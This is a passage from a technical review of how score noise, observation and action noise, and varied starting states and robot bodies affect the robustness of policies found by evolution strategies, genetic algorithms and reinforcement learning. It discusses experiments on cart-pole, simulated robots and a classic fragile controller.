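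Noisier scores therefore require larger mutations, with σ* growing as the square root of s. In practice, score noise may most often lead to flat solutions indirectly, because the larger σ produces the flatness. Lehman and colleagues remark that the randomness of the Humanoid task leaves little choice but to use a fairly large σ, since the noise could otherwise mask the effect of the perturbations.

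With σ fixed, score noise also acts a little like a higher temperature. Close to a peak the gradient is small, so c is roughly σ‖g‖/s if curvature adds little to the spread of the scores. The average step is then (ασ/s) · g, while each weight still moves at random by α/√N. Matching these to the Langevin formula gives λ = ασ/s and

T = αs / (2Nσ)

Doubling the score noise doubles this temperature, which slightly strengthens the preference for broad peaks. But the search also climbs half as fast and wanders further from the top.

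Noise can sometimes help a search explore. In *Learning and evolution* (2023), a method that combined evolution with learning significantly outperformed evolution alone in the noisy condition. The paper suggests that a random element in the fitness lets learning explore more of the search space. These results show how well the controllers scored, not how well they coped with faulty sensors.

Random errors in the score also give the search no information about which policies can cope with different conditions, which is a reason not to expect much robustness from them. Pagliuca and Nolfi (2018), in *Robust Optimization through Neuroevolution*, distinguish these errors from changes in the conditions of an episode. With measuring errors, each policy still has only one true score. When conditions vary, a policy has a different true score in each condition, and these differences show which policies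 can cope.

### Perturbing a design before scoring it

Engineers faced a version of this problem long before anyone evolved large neural networks, because a factory cannot make a part to the exact dimensions in the drawing. A good design has to work despite small production errors. A common approach in robust optimisation is to add random errors to a design, score the altered version, and assign that score to the intended design. The search then maximises the average score under production error. Pagliuca and Nolfi list other goals researchers have used, such as the best worst-case score, the smallest variation in score, and the largest disturbance a design can tolerate.

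An evolution strategy already perturbs the weights, so production error only makes the perturbation larger. If the search perturbs the weights by σ and production error perturbs them again by ρ, the total perturbation has size √(σ² + ρ²), and the average return is the same as if the search had used that larger value for σ.

Added noise makes more difference to a genetic algorithm, which otherwise scores each policy only at its own exact weights. With ρ = 0.02, policies at the top of the two peaks would average the same scores as in the evolution strategy's case, 4.5 on the sharp peak and 7.4 on the broad one. But a single perturbation per policy may not be enough. About 26% of policies at the top of the sharp peak would still score above 8 by luck, and no policy on the broad peak can score that high, so an algorithm that keeps only the top scorers would still choose the sharp peak. Averaging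 over 25 perturbations mostly fixes this, because the sharp peak's averages then have a standard deviation of about 0.7 and rarely reach 7.4.

All these extra tests take time. *Accelerating Evolutionary Strategy via Rao-Blackwellizing Realization of Uncertain Input* (Nakashima and Kobayashi, August 2026) proposes a faster method, PAES, for cases where one can measure what the factory made. Suppose the search proposes a part 0.1 mm longer than the current design, but the factory makes it 0.2 mm shorter, and this part works well. An ordinary evolution strategy moves towards longer parts because it updates using the proposed length, whereas PAES uses the measured length and moves towards shorter ones.

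Let θ̄ be the current centre, θᵢ the requested design and xᵢ the realised one. The ordinary update weights θᵢ − θ̄ by the score, while PAES weights xᵢ − θ̄. Nakashima and Kobayashi prove that the PAES gradient estimate has the same average as the ordinary one and never a larger variance. The proof uses Rao-Blackwellisation, a standard way to reduce an estimate's variance by averaging out irrelevant randomness. On a linear landscape with many weights, the ordinary estimate has about 1 + ρ²/σ² times the variance of the PAES estimate. If production error (ρ) is as large as the search's own perturbations (σ), PAES therefore needs about half as many trials for the same accuracy.

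PAES ended closer to the optimum than the other method on most of 24 standard test functions with 40 variables each. Neither method made much progress on one function with many small optima arranged in a lattice, because the input noise had averaged them out and left almost no slope to follow.

The saving is smaller than it looks for simulated policies, because researchers who perturb a network's weights already know the realised weights, and an ordinary evolution strategy with a larger σ would give the same update. PAES offers more when the noise enters somewhere other than the weights. In tests on agents, the "design" is a policy and the realised version is the sequence of states and actions in an episode. PAES learned cart-pole, Pendulum and Swimmer (a simulated swimming robot) in fewer generations than the ordinary method. On Pendulum, it also made use of noise in the actions, while the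 same noise made the ordinary evolution strategy worse.

### Evidence under noisy observations

All of this noise is applied to weights, scores or designs, or in a few cases to actions. It would help with a faulty sensor only if it also made the policy's actions less sensitive to its input, and a policy can tolerate changed weights and still be sensitive to its input. Pagliuca and Nolfi say only that solutions robust to changed parameters "might" be more robust than average to a changed environment.

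No published experiment seems to have trained policies using an evolution strategy with Langevin noise, a gradually shrinking σ or a high mutation rate, and then tested them under fresh observation noise. The closest experiments did only part of this. Nakashima and Kobayashi shrank σ from 0.2 to 0.05 over 5,000 generations of training on Swimmer. When σ started at 0.05 instead, both methods failed in about half the runs, so the extra noise clearly helped the search. But Nakashima and Kobayashi measured how fast the policies learned, and scored them without noise. The Atari tests by Such and colleagues added observation noise, but they compared different algorithms, not different amounts of search noise.

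A fair test would train the same network with several values of σ, or with and without Langevin noise, and pick policies with equal returns under clean observations. It would then add fresh noise to the observations at every step and compare the returns. It should also record the size of the input weights, which a larger σ can increase.

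## Training on noisy observations

Adding more noise to the weights or the update leaves the agent's sensors accurate, so the scores still don't measure how a policy acts on a wrong reading. The direct remedy is to add noise to the observations while the search scores its candidates. At every step, the simulator computes the true state s, draws a new random error τη and gives the policy s + τη. The policy's action then changes the true state, and the reward also depends on the true state. The search uses the resulting returns as usual, so the evolution strategy, the cross-entropy method and the genetic algorithm all work unchanged.

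### What noisy scoring selects for

Take a policy whose actions vary smoothly with its input, and suppose that a deviation δ from its chosen action lowers the return by (q/2)‖δ‖², where q is a constant. An observation error τη shifts the action by about τD_sη, where D_s again holds the rate at which each part of the action changes with each observed number. The entries of η are independent with variance 1, so the average of ‖D_sη‖² is the sum of the squared entries of D_s. If S stands for that sum, noisy observations cost the policy an average of

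(q/2) · τ² · S

at each step. With q = 2 and τ = 0.1, a policy with S = 100 loses 1 per step, while a policy with S = 10,000 loses 100. A search with accurate sensors would rate the two as equal.

The stray weight of 40 in the earlier two-weight policy had no effect on clean episodes. When its input is noisy, the weight makes the policy push the wrong way far more often, so the search favors smaller values.

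Training with noisy observations can make a policy's score less reliable. If noisy sensors raise the standard deviation of a policy's returns from 10 to 40, the search needs 16 times as many episodes to measure its average equally well. In *Evolving Neural Networks through a Reverse Encoding Tree*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2020) evolved cart-pole controllers with four versions of NEAT, a genetic algorithm that alters a network's wiring as well as its weights, and ran each version 1,000 times. All four failed more often as the observation noise rose, apparently because the search lacked a usable signal, and in a few of the noisiest settings none of them succeeded. The experiment measured whether the search could find a working policy under noise, not how well a finished policy copes with it.

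### Li's cart-pole experiment

Li trained policies at several noise levels and tested each policy at every level. The task was cart-pole with episodes of at most 200 steps, and Li searched for the four weights of the linear policy using the cross-entropy method, a genetic algorithm and random search. Random search works much like an evolution strategy, since it tests mirrored pairs of perturbations around a centre and moves the centre according to the difference in their returns.

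The noise level β during training was 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 1. Combining these four levels with three random seeds, three algorithms and four versions of the reward gave 144 policies. The experiment ran in about two hours on a laptop processor.

The genetic algorithm gave the clearest result. The table shows its returns as a share of what the policies trained without noise earned in noise-free tests.

| Test noise β | Trained at β = 0 | Trained at 0.25 | Trained at 0.5 | Trained at 1 |
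|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

(The printed row labels are all identical, and the text misnames a test level, but Li's account of the first row settles which way the table runs.)

At the highest test noise (β = 1), training at the same noise level raised the relative return from 0.36 to 0.61. If the clean-trained policies lasted the full 200 steps in clean tests, that is a rise from 72 steps to 122. Weak training noise fully protected against weak test noise, but at β = 1 it raised the relative return only to 0.39.

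Training with noise did not lower scores in clean tests, probably because the return is capped. Many sets of four weights can keep the pole up for 200 steps with accurate sensors. They all score 200, so a search without noise can't distinguish between them, whereas a noisy search can select the ones that tolerate noise better. Scaling all the weights together doesn't change this policy's actions, so the improvement must have come from a change in the relative weights given to the four observed numbers.

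Li also reports robustness ratios averaged over all three algorithms, and reads them as further evidence that training noise helps. They do not show this. Each ratio divides by the return at the policy's own training noise, so a policy that trained at β = 1, where every policy does badly, gets a ratio of 2.36 in a clean test simply because the clean test is easier. Dividing each column by its first entry removes the effect:

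| Test noise β | Trained at β = 0 | Trained at 0.25 | Trained at 0.5 | Trained at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

The columns are nearly identical, so averaged over the algorithms, policies lost about the same share of their return to test noise whatever noise they had trained with. If both tables describe the same policies, other results must have offset the genetic algorithm's gain, presumably those for random search and the cross-entropy method, which Li does not report separately. The evidence for noisy training therefore comes from one algorithm, three seeds and a policy with four weights.

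The policies trained without noise are also relevant to the older idea that perturbing the weights is enough to make a policy robust. Under noise, the genetic algorithm's policies had the highest average return, but their returns also varied increasingly between seeds. Random search, the closest of the three methods to an evolution strategy, had no such advantage. But Li kept the best policy found so far instead of the one at the centre of the perturbations, which may have lost some of the centre's tolerance to noise.

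### Rewarding flatness directly

The four versions of the reward tested whether a search that explicitly prefers flat regions would find policies that tolerate noisy observations. Li replaced the return R with

R′ = R − α_R · σ_R − α_π · σ_π

Here σ_R measures how much the policy's return varies from one episode to the next, and σ_π measures how much it varies under small random changes to the weights. The second term directly penalizes a lack of flatness. The pair (α_R, α_π) was (0, 0), (0.5, 0), (0, 0.5) or (0.25, 0.25).

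Li shows the results only for policies trained with clean observations. The penalties made the cross-entropy method's returns higher or steadier at some noise levels but hurt it at others. Random search and the genetic algorithm did better without them. With the pure flatness penalty, the genetic algorithm's returns became steadier, but they were low as soon as the tests included noise. Steady returns alone don't show that a policy is good, because a policy that reliably drops the pole after 50 steps has them too.

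So selecting for flatness did not reliably make policies tolerant of noisy sensors. Li suspects that the penalties made the policies too cautious, discouraged exploration and hid the true reward. A more mundane explanation may be that the penalties were too large. The printed formulas for both spreads lack a square root, which makes them variances. If half of the altered copies score 100 and the other half 200, the standard deviation is 50 but the variance is 2,500. With α_π = 0.5, the penalty would be 25 using the standard deviation and 1,250 using the variance, which is more than six times the highest possible return. If the program followed the printed formula, the return hardly affected the search.

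### When noisy training makes things worse

In gradient-trained agents, noisy training has sometimes done nothing but harm. Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022), in *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*, used a cart-pole in which the agent chooses how hard to push and earns the most by keeping the cart exactly at the centre. They trained PPO with various levels of white noise, meaning errors drawn afresh at every step. They did the same with RAP, a method that trains the agent against a population of adversaries. (They also tested SAC, but only after clean training.)

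At almost every level of test noise, both agents did best when they had trained without noise. Noise in the observations had the worst effect. As soon as training included it, the return dropped to nearly zero, even in tests without noise.

Two details suggest that the fault lay in the learning. The first is that clean-trained agents had already coped fairly well with white noise in their observations, so the task was not hopeless. The second comes from a supplementary experiment, in which Glossop and colleagues varied the length of the pole and the masses of pole and cart during training. When they tested PPO under combined observation and action noise, this reduced the average error from 2.53 to 0.35. Policies that tolerate noise therefore exist and PPO can represent them. (The 2.53 is a shaky figure, with a standard deviation of 5.96, so a few bad failures may account for much of it.)

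Glossop and colleagues doubled PPO's training to 2 million steps to check whether agents trained with noise did worse because they had trained too little. These agents still did worse, but the team reports this check only for noise in the forces on the pole. The researchers suggest that the agent failed to learn the behaviour of the cart-pole and of the noise at the same time.

PPO does not always react this way. In the bachelor's thesis *Evaluating and Enhancing the Robustness of Proximal Policy Optimization to Test-Time Corruptions*, Rodić (2025) trained it on a simulated motorway with and without noise. At the highest test noise, the agent trained with noise kept a return of more than 18, while the return of the agent trained without noise fell from about 30 to about 10.

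In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) examined the learning process itself. They trained SAC on three simulated robots, adding fresh noise to every observation. SAC stores past experience and reuses it many times. It also trains a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward will follow each action. Even mild noise seriously hurt performance on the two harder tasks, making a four-legged robot run and a humanoid walk.

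They mainly suspected a loss of plasticity, a network's ability to fit new data. To measure it, they took the critic's current predictions, shifted each one by a random amount, trained the critic briefly on these new targets and recorded the fraction by which the error fell. If the error fell from 0.5 to 0.1, the plasticity would be 0.8. On the four-legged robot, most of the runs that learned nothing had lost almost all their plasticity, and more noise led to more such runs.

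Resetting all the networks every 200,000 steps helped on the harder tasks, and its advantage over the three tasks combined grew with the observation noise. Noise could harm plasticity, but on the easiest task, a two-legged runner, it tended to preserve it, perhaps by keeping the agent from settling early on a simple behaviour.

The worst case was the four-legged robot under the strongest noise, where the critic's predictions grew without limit. The critic learns from targets that include its own prediction for the next step, so an overestimate can raise those targets and lead to larger overestimates. Bordne and Biedenkapp conclude that preventing this instability matters more for SAC than preventing overfitting to early, noisy data.

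An evolution strategy or a genetic algorithm has no critic and no store of old experience, so it cannot fail in this way. Observation noise affects it only through the returns, and averaging over episodes can reduce that effect. This fits the earlier results of Flageat and colleagues on the four-legged Ant, where the evolution strategy learned well from noisy observations while SAC and TD3 learned almost nothing. It may also explain why Li's genetic algorithm gained from noise that would have ruined PPO in the experiments of Glossop and colleagues, but this is only a guess because the two cart-pole tasks differ in many other ways.

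### The best policy under noise can be nearly unstable

A policy can make the best possible use of noisy readings and still fail at the slightest change in something else. Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrate this with an example from 1978 by the control theorist J. C. Doyle. The state x consists of two numbers, and a controller sends a command u at each step:

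x_next = A x + B u + w

y = C x + v

A, B and C are fixed matrices, w is process noise (random pushes from outside), and y is a reading of the first state number with sensor noise v. Without control, the state grows by about 10% per step. The controller must minimise an average cost, which rises with the square of the command and, much more steeply, with the square of the sum of the two state numbers.

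Problems of this type have an exact solution. The best controller keeps a running estimate x̂ of the state and acts on that:

x̂_next = A x̂ + B u + L(y − C x̂)

u = −K x̂

The first line is a Kalman filter, which predicts the next state and then corrects the prediction by L times the gap between the actual and expected readings. The second line turns this estimate into a command. No other controller has a lower average cost with these noisy readings.

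Yet this one becomes unstable, so that the state swings ever further from zero, if the commands act 0.07% more strongly than the model assumes. To see why, suppose that the real effect of a command is Δ times what the model predicts, and let e = x − x̂ be the error of the estimate. Subtracting the estimator's equation from the true one gives

e_next = (A − LC) e + (Δ − 1) B u + noise

The command drops out of the error only when Δ = 1. Otherwise, each command adds to the error, and the error distorts the next command. The optimal controller can tolerate very little of this feedback. According to the matrices in the paper, its slowest disturbances shrink by only about 0.3% per step even when the model is perfect. The average cost does not penalize this small margin, because Δ is exactly 1 in every episode it covers.

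Venkataraman and Seiler then searched for a controller without using the model, as a learning agent would. Their policy had four adjustable parameters and its own memory. They ran gradient ascent on the return, starting from each of 30,000 random points.

| | Average cost | Effect of commands that keeps the system stable |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal controller | 137,300 | 0.980 to 1.0007 times the model's value |
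| Best policy found by search | 148,800 | 0.963 to 1.011 times the model's value |

The searched policy was slightly less fragile, but mainly because it was slightly further from the optimum. A population-based search that maximises the same average return would move toward the same fragile controller.

Training with more process noise makes the margins even smaller on this example, although it seems a natural fix. Process noise is equally strong whatever the policy does, so the best response to more of it is to react more strongly. An error in Δ instead multiplies the command, so it does more harm to a policy that relies on strong and exactly calibrated pushes.

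Adding this second kind of error during training did improve robustness. Venkataraman and Seiler multiplied the command by 1 + δ, with δ drawn at random between −b and b for each round of data collection. They tried values of b up to 0.4 and repeated the search 20 times for each. As b increased, the stability margin widened and the average cost rose. They found the same trade-off in a simplified model of a flexible aircraft.

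All these searches included sensor noise, but it did not prevent the fragility. Training on noisy observations should therefore be expected to protect only against noisy observations. Robustness to weak motors or a heavier robot requires varying motor strength and the robot's mass during training as well.

### How much noise, and of what kind

Too little training noise leaves a policy exposed, while too much makes it distrust sensors that are in fact good. A one-number example shows the balance. Let the true state s have mean 0 and variance 1, let the sensor report s plus noise of standard deviation τ, and let the agent estimate s by multiplying the reading by k. The average squared error is

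(1 − k)² + k²τ²

It is lowest at k = 1/(1 + τ²). An agent trained without noise uses k = 1, one trained at τ = 0.5 uses 0.8, and one trained at τ = 1 uses 0.5.

| Test noise τ | Trained at τ = 0 (k = 1) | Trained at 0.5 (k = 0.8) | Trained at 1 (k = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.50 |

In every row, the agent trained at the matching noise level performs best. Training with too little noise raises error more here than training with too much. The agent trained without noise has an excess error of 0.50 in the noisiest test, while the agent trained with the most noise has an excess error of 0.25 in the clean test.

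Training with too much noise barely hurt Li's genetic algorithm. This fits its policy's sign rule, under which halving every reading would not change the push. A robot that has to choose how hard to push would act too weakly after such training. The best strategy can also change with the noise, as with the robot that should avoid the ledge when its sensors are poor. If that robot trains with too much noise, it will take the long way round unnecessarily.

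In 1995, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested the idea on hardware in *Noise and The Reality Gap*. They evolved controllers in simulation for two tasks, avoiding obstacles and driving towards a lamp, and then ran them on a Khepera, a two-wheeled robot less than 6 centimetres across. They built the simulator from measurements of the real robot, including how much its sensors and motors varied. For each task, they ran the genetic algorithm five times with no noise, five times with the measured noise and five times with twice the measured noise. They then scored by eye how closely each controller's behaviour on the robot resembled its behaviour in simulation.

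The match was very good with realistic amounts of noise. *Noise and The Reality Gap* had started from the opposite idea, that noise beyond the measured level might blur the simulator's faults. *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality*, which reviews this and an earlier study, also favours simulated conditions close to the real ones. Too much noise could mislead a search by making up for a controller's weaknesses. For instance, a simulated robot with jittery wheels may shake itself out of a corner where the real one would stay stuck. The evidence is old and partly subjective, and the noise affected sensors and motors together, so the effect of sensor noise alone remains largely unclear.

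Training noise should match the errors an agent will face in duration as well as size. When Glossop and colleagues tested clean-trained agents on faulty observations, white noise and a large error lasting two steps did little harm, but every agent soon failed when the error rose and fell in a repeating wave. A policy can average away errors that change at every step, but the mean of several readings that are all 0.1 too high is still 0.1 too high. Training on white noise alone may therefore teach an agent to rely on averaging, which fails when a sensor drifts.

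### What memory adds

To average readings at all, a policy has to remember them, and the policies in Li's experiment could not. Kalman filters show how much they were missing. Suppose that a single number drifts at random, with variance W per step, and that a sensor reads it with noise of variance V. Before each reading, the filter's error has some variance P. The reading reduces it to PV/(P + V), and then the drift adds W, so the error settles where

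P = PV/(P + V) + W

With V = 1 and W = 1, the standard deviation of the error just after a reading is 0.79, slightly below the sensor's own 1. Lowering W to 0.01 reduces it to 0.31. Memory therefore helps most when the state changes little between readings relative to the sensor noise.

A network can learn something similar if part of its output feeds back as input at the next step. Jakobi and colleagues evolved networks of this kind, with time delays in the connections, but did not compare them with networks without memory. Rodić made that comparison for PPO. The version with memory had an LSTM, a standard network layer that learns what to keep and forget. Both versions trained for 100,000 steps on clean observations, with five seeds each. The next table gives the return with memory minus the return without it.

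| Test noise σ | Cart-pole | Motorway driving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −229 | not listed |
| 0.1 | −248 | −4.9 |
| 0.2 | −259 | −6.3 |
| 0.3 | −63 | +2.1 |
| 0.4 | +121 | +4.2 |
| 0.5 | +132 | +3.6 |

Memory hurt performance when the noise was weak and helped when it was strong. On cart-pole, plain PPO fell from nearly 500 steps in clean tests to about 160 at σ = 0.5, while the version with memory lasted about 270 steps in clean tests and 290 at σ = 0.5. The noise barely affected the version with memory, but it was a poor policy even without noise, perhaps because 100,000 training steps were too few to train the extra layer. It still ranks first on cart-pole by Rodić's summary measure, which is related to the robustness ratio.

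Neither version needed to learn to filter noise, because the readings in training were accurate. Combining memory with noisy training is therefore the better test of memory. On the motorway at the highest noise level, that combination did slightly better than noisy training alone, and both did far better than plain PPO. The thesis is a weak source for more detailed conclusions, because it gives the training noise as both 0.1 and 0.2 and contradicts itself about which version did best.

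Memory can also introduce a weakness. Venkataraman and Seiler note that when a controller like Doyle's can measure the whole state accurately, the optimal feedback has provably good stability margins. That guarantee disappears when the controller has to estimate the state from noisy readings, because the estimate depends on a model of what the commands will do. A trained network with memory may implicitly contain such a model, so a test with noisy sensors should be accompanied by one in which the motors are slightly stronger or weaker than in training.

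## Varying actions, bodies and starting conditions

Doyle's controller handled noisy sensors well but became unstable when its commands acted 0.07% too strongly. Real robots also differ from their simulators in weight, friction and starting posture. The usual remedy is to vary these conditions during the search. Each episode can start from a different state, random noise can alter each motor command, or the body can change between generations. A policy that relies on one set of conditions then scores badly in the others.

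### Luck with the conditions

Varied conditions also make scores harder to compare. Suppose policy A is 5 points better than policy B, but the starting state shifts each score up or down with a standard deviation of 20. If each policy gets its own random start, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 28, and A scores higher only 57% of the time. If both get the same start, and it shifts both scores equally, A always scores higher.

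Milano and Nolfi (2022), in *Qualitative Differences Between Evolutionary Strategies and Reinforcement Learning Methods*, point out that PPO, unlike OpenAI's evolution strategy, corrects for this kind of luck. PPO learns to predict the return from each state and updates the policy using the advantage, which is the actual return minus the predicted one. A hard start lowers both the actual and predicted returns, so most of its effect cancels out if the prediction is accurate.

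They tested this on Slime Volley, a simple volleyball game against a fixed opponent. Early in training the agent rarely reaches the ball, so its score depends mostly on which way the ball is launched. PPO quickly learned to play well, but the evolution strategy failed. The researchers then made every second launch the reverse of the one before, at the same speed, so each side received the same number of launches. The evolution strategy learned this version, although the range of launches was as wide as before. It did even better when both copies in each mirrored pair faced the same launches (p < 0.01 over ten runs).

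### Random starting states

Pagliuca and Nolfi test every candidate in a generation on the same random starting states, one per episode, so no candidate gets easier starts than another. The search may then keep selecting policies that happen to suit those starts, so they draw new ones every few generations. To choose the final policy, they test the best candidate of each generation on a separate, fixed set of episodes and keep the one that scores highest.

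Their main test was a harder version of cart-pole with two poles on the same cart, one half as long as the other. The sensors measure the cart's position and the two poles' angles but not velocities. The starting position and speed of the cart and both poles varied, with the cart starting anywhere in the middle 81% of the track. The score is the fraction of 1,000 steps that the policy survives, averaged over the test episodes. Some starts are probably impossible to recover from, so the best possible score is likely below 1.

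Pagliuca and Nolfi compared five algorithms. CMA-ES and xNES adapt a Gaussian distribution of weights, including which weights vary together, while sNES adapts only one variance per weight. NEAT also evolves the network's wiring. SSS is simple: each parent has one child, and the best half of parents and children survive. It had outperformed several other algorithms on easier double-pole tasks. Pagliuca, Milano and Nolfi (2018) had already stressed the importance of varied conditions in *Maximizing adaptive power in neuroevolution*.

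The next table shows the average score over 40 runs when each candidate played 20 episodes. The last column is the gain from varying the starting conditions, divided by the standard deviation between runs.

| Algorithm | Same starts throughout | New starts every generation | Best result | Gain, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xNES | 0.521 | 0.567 | 0.567 (every generation) | 1.3 |
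| CMA-ES | 0.364 | 0.455 | 0.571 (every 25 generations) | 2.6 |
| sNES | 0.325 | 0.483 | 0.483 (every generation) | 2.2 |
| SSS | 0.043 | 0.151 | 0.335 (every 10 generations) | 3.8 |
| NEAT | 0.174 | 0.166 | 0.194 (every 50 generations) | 0.2 |

Changing the starting states helped every algorithm except NEAT, where the difference was not significant. SSS gained the most, because with fixed starting states it found policies that almost always failed from new ones, even though it had tested each candidate from 20 different states. All the scores in the table are probably slightly too high, because Pagliuca and Nolfi report the chosen policy's score on the same 500 episodes they used to choose it.

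The number of episodes per candidate mattered even more. With new starts every generation, xNES scored 0.087 with one episode, 0.508 with 10, 0.607 with 100 and 0.517 with 1,000. The total number of episodes was fixed, so testing each candidate on more episodes left fewer generations.

CMA-ES and xNES also did best in a car-racing simulator, where each episode began at a random point on the circuit. The best evolved driver scored 5,078, about 9% more than the 4,659 scored by Inferno, the simulator's best human-written driver, which had a full description of the circuit. The evolved driver had trained on that one circuit and car, so the result shows that it can handle different starting points but not whether it can handle new roads. In a third task, ten robots had to collect food and bring it to a nest whose position changed between episodes. sNES did as well as CMA-ES and xNES on this task.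 The most common solution was a moving loop of robots with one end anchored at the nest.

Pagliuca and Nolfi suggest that methods that optimise a distribution of weights did well partly because they select for tolerance of changed weights, which tends to come with tolerance of changed environments. They cite a study of yeast genes by Lehner (2010) to support the link between the two kinds of tolerance. But they did not measure how well their policies tolerated changed weights, and they also suggest that these methods may have done well because they estimate the gradient. sNES also optimises a distribution of weights, yet it did not differ significantly from SSS or NEAT on the car-racing task. The comparison is therefore a good reason to use CMA-ES or xNES on such tasks, but only weak evidence that tolerance of changed weights made the difference.

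### Noise in the actions

Milano and Nolfi also used OpenAI's evolution strategy to train policies for three simulated robots, with three versions of action noise. In the first, the policy's commands went to the motors unchanged. In the second, each command received Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The third used PPO's kind of noise, whose size starts near 1.0, and training can adjust it.

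| Compared with no action noise | Hopper | Walker2D | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise of 0.01 | Better | No significant difference | Better |
| Adjustable noise, starting near 1.0 | Worse | Worse | Worse |

All the differences marked better or worse are statistically reliable (p < 0.001), but Milano and Nolfi show the scores only as box plots, so we don't know exactly how large the differences are. The large noise may also have lowered the scores by disturbing the robots, whether or not it harmed the search.

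Several differences likely explain why the evolution strategy tolerates less action noise than PPO. PPO explores through this noise, recording the action it drew and making that action more likely if the result was better than expected. An evolution strategy ignores the individual draws, so they only add randomness to the score, and it has no advantage estimate to filter that randomness out. PAES, which does use what happened in the episode, was able to benefit from action noise on Pendulum, while the noise hurt the ordinary evolution strategy.

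Training with little action noise also lets the search find policies that depend on precise control. On the Atari games Centipede and Breakout, the evolution strategy learned to move the player to one spot and keep it there. PPO could not hold a position exactly because its actions were noisy, so in Breakout it had to learn to intercept the ball from many places. Staying still was the better strategy in Centipede but the worse one in Breakout.

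### How much variation the search can tolerate

In *The Role of Morphological Variation in Evolutionary Robotics*, Carvalho and Nolfi (2022) found that the same evolution strategy can cope with action noise far above 0.01. They use "morphological variation" to mean changes in starting posture and noise in the motors, and the robots' bodies kept the same shape throughout.

To measure how much luck affects selection, they scored the same population twice and compared the rankings. If r₁ᵢ and r₂ᵢ are the two ranks of candidate i in a population of s, the impact of the variation is

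IV = (1/s) · Σᵢ |r₁ᵢ − r₂ᵢ| / (s − 1)

IV is 0 if the rankings agree and about 0.333 if the scores are pure luck. The signal-to-noise ratio is defined as (0.333 − IV) / 0.333.

When the starting angles of the joints varied by 0.1 radians, this ratio ranged from 25% for Hopper to 3% for Humanoid. With a population of 40, Hopper's ratio means that the average candidate moved about 10 places between the two rankings, compared with 13 if luck alone had set the rankings. The evolution strategy still learned to move four of the five robots effectively, using reward functions designed for evolution. It failed on Humanoid, but succeeded in most runs when the variation was only 0.03 radians. Poor rankings can still be useful because each update combines the whole population's scores, so some of the errors cancel.

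Carvalho and Nolfi then tried action noise of 0.01, 0.3 and 0.6 on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant. They call these values variances, but they may well be standard deviations, because the same paper gives "variances" of posture in radians, and a variance would be in radians squared. Policies trained with large action noise coped better with it, and 0.3 worked best overall. Increasing the noise gradually, within an episode or over the generations, brought no further benefit.

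This is compatible with Milano and Nolfi, whose large noise started near 1.0. Their Hopper training also appears to have lasted 2 million steps, while Carvalho and Nolfi allowed 50 million, which gave a search slowed by noise much longer to make progress.

More surprisingly, policies trained with action noise of 0.3 did better than policies trained with 0.01, even in tests at 0.01. This happened with the standard reward, which gives 1 point per step for staying upright. A robot can score about 1,000 points per episode by standing still, and many did. Large action noise made the search less likely to get stuck on this strategy, so at least part of the gain came from making up for a poor reward function. With the reward designed for evolution, the amount of action noise made no significant difference to Ant's score in the low-noise test (p = 0.138).

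Carvalho and Nolfi conclude that the search tolerates noise in the actions much better than variation in the starting posture. A robot can correct for a noisy action over the next few steps, but a bad starting posture can make it fall before it can recover. An episode also contains up to 1,000 draws of action noise but only one starting posture, so the effects of action noise partly average out. The two are hard to compare directly, though, because noise in motor commands and variation in posture, measured in radians, have no common scale, and the action-noise tests did not include Humanoid, which suffered most from varied postures.

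### When extra episodes do not help

Carvalho and Nolfi also scored each candidate on 1, 2, 3, 5 or 10 episodes. Unlike Pagliuca and Nolfi, they increased total training in proportion to the number of episodes. A search with ten episodes per candidate therefore ran for as many generations as a search with one, so the extra episodes should only have helped.

They report the Kruskal-Wallis statistic H, which tests whether groups of results differ in rank. With 10 runs in each of the five groups, H/49 is the share of the variation in rank that the number of episodes explains, and this share would be about 8% by chance alone.

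| Task | H | Share of variation explained | Effect of more episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 17.9 | 36% | Better |
| Ant | 23.3 | 47% | Better |
| Humanoid | 25.8 | 53% | Better |
| HalfCheetah | 5.2 | 11% | Not significant |
| Walker2D | 25.6 | 52% | Worse |

The harm on Walker2D was about as consistent as the benefit on Humanoid. Carvalho and Nolfi suggest that scoring policies over many episodes favours mediocre but reliable ones. That cannot be the whole explanation, since the final test also averaged ten episodes and would have rewarded the same reliability. A better explanation is their other suggestion, that inaccurate scores occasionally favour a worse policy, which can help the search leave a local optimum.

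### Different bodies

Triebold and Yaman (2023) used xNES on four tasks and varied the bodies in *Evolving generalist controllers to handle a wide range of morphological variations*. They changed the length and mass of the pole in cart-pole, the length and width of a two-legged walker's legs, and the leg segments of Ant and Walker2D. The training sets contained 1, 16, 25, 49 or 64 bodies, and they ran each combination of task and set 30 times.

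The algorithm used one body per generation and switched to another for the next. It also tested each generation's best candidate on all the bodies and stored it if its average score beat the previous record. When progress stopped, the algorithm removed the bodies on which the stored policy scored more than one standard deviation worse than its average, and later evolved a separate policy for them.

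Policies trained on many bodies did better on average across the range and also worked on bodies not used in training. But on any one body, they did worse than a specialist evolved for it, whereas Carvalho and Nolfi found that action noise improved policies without such a loss. The best way to walk depends on leg length, and these policies received no information about their bodies. Their networks also had no memory to infer this from the robot's movements, so one policy had to compromise between bodies.

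Barba, Yaman and Iacca (2024), in *The Effect of Training Schedules on Morphological Robustness and Generalization*, found that drawing training bodies from a continuous range gave more robust policies than using a fixed set of 36. Generalisation improved when they drew mostly extreme bodies. They used a Beta distribution with both parameters at 0.1, which puts about 81% of the draws for each dimension in the top or bottom tenth of its range. The order of the bodies also had a significant effect.

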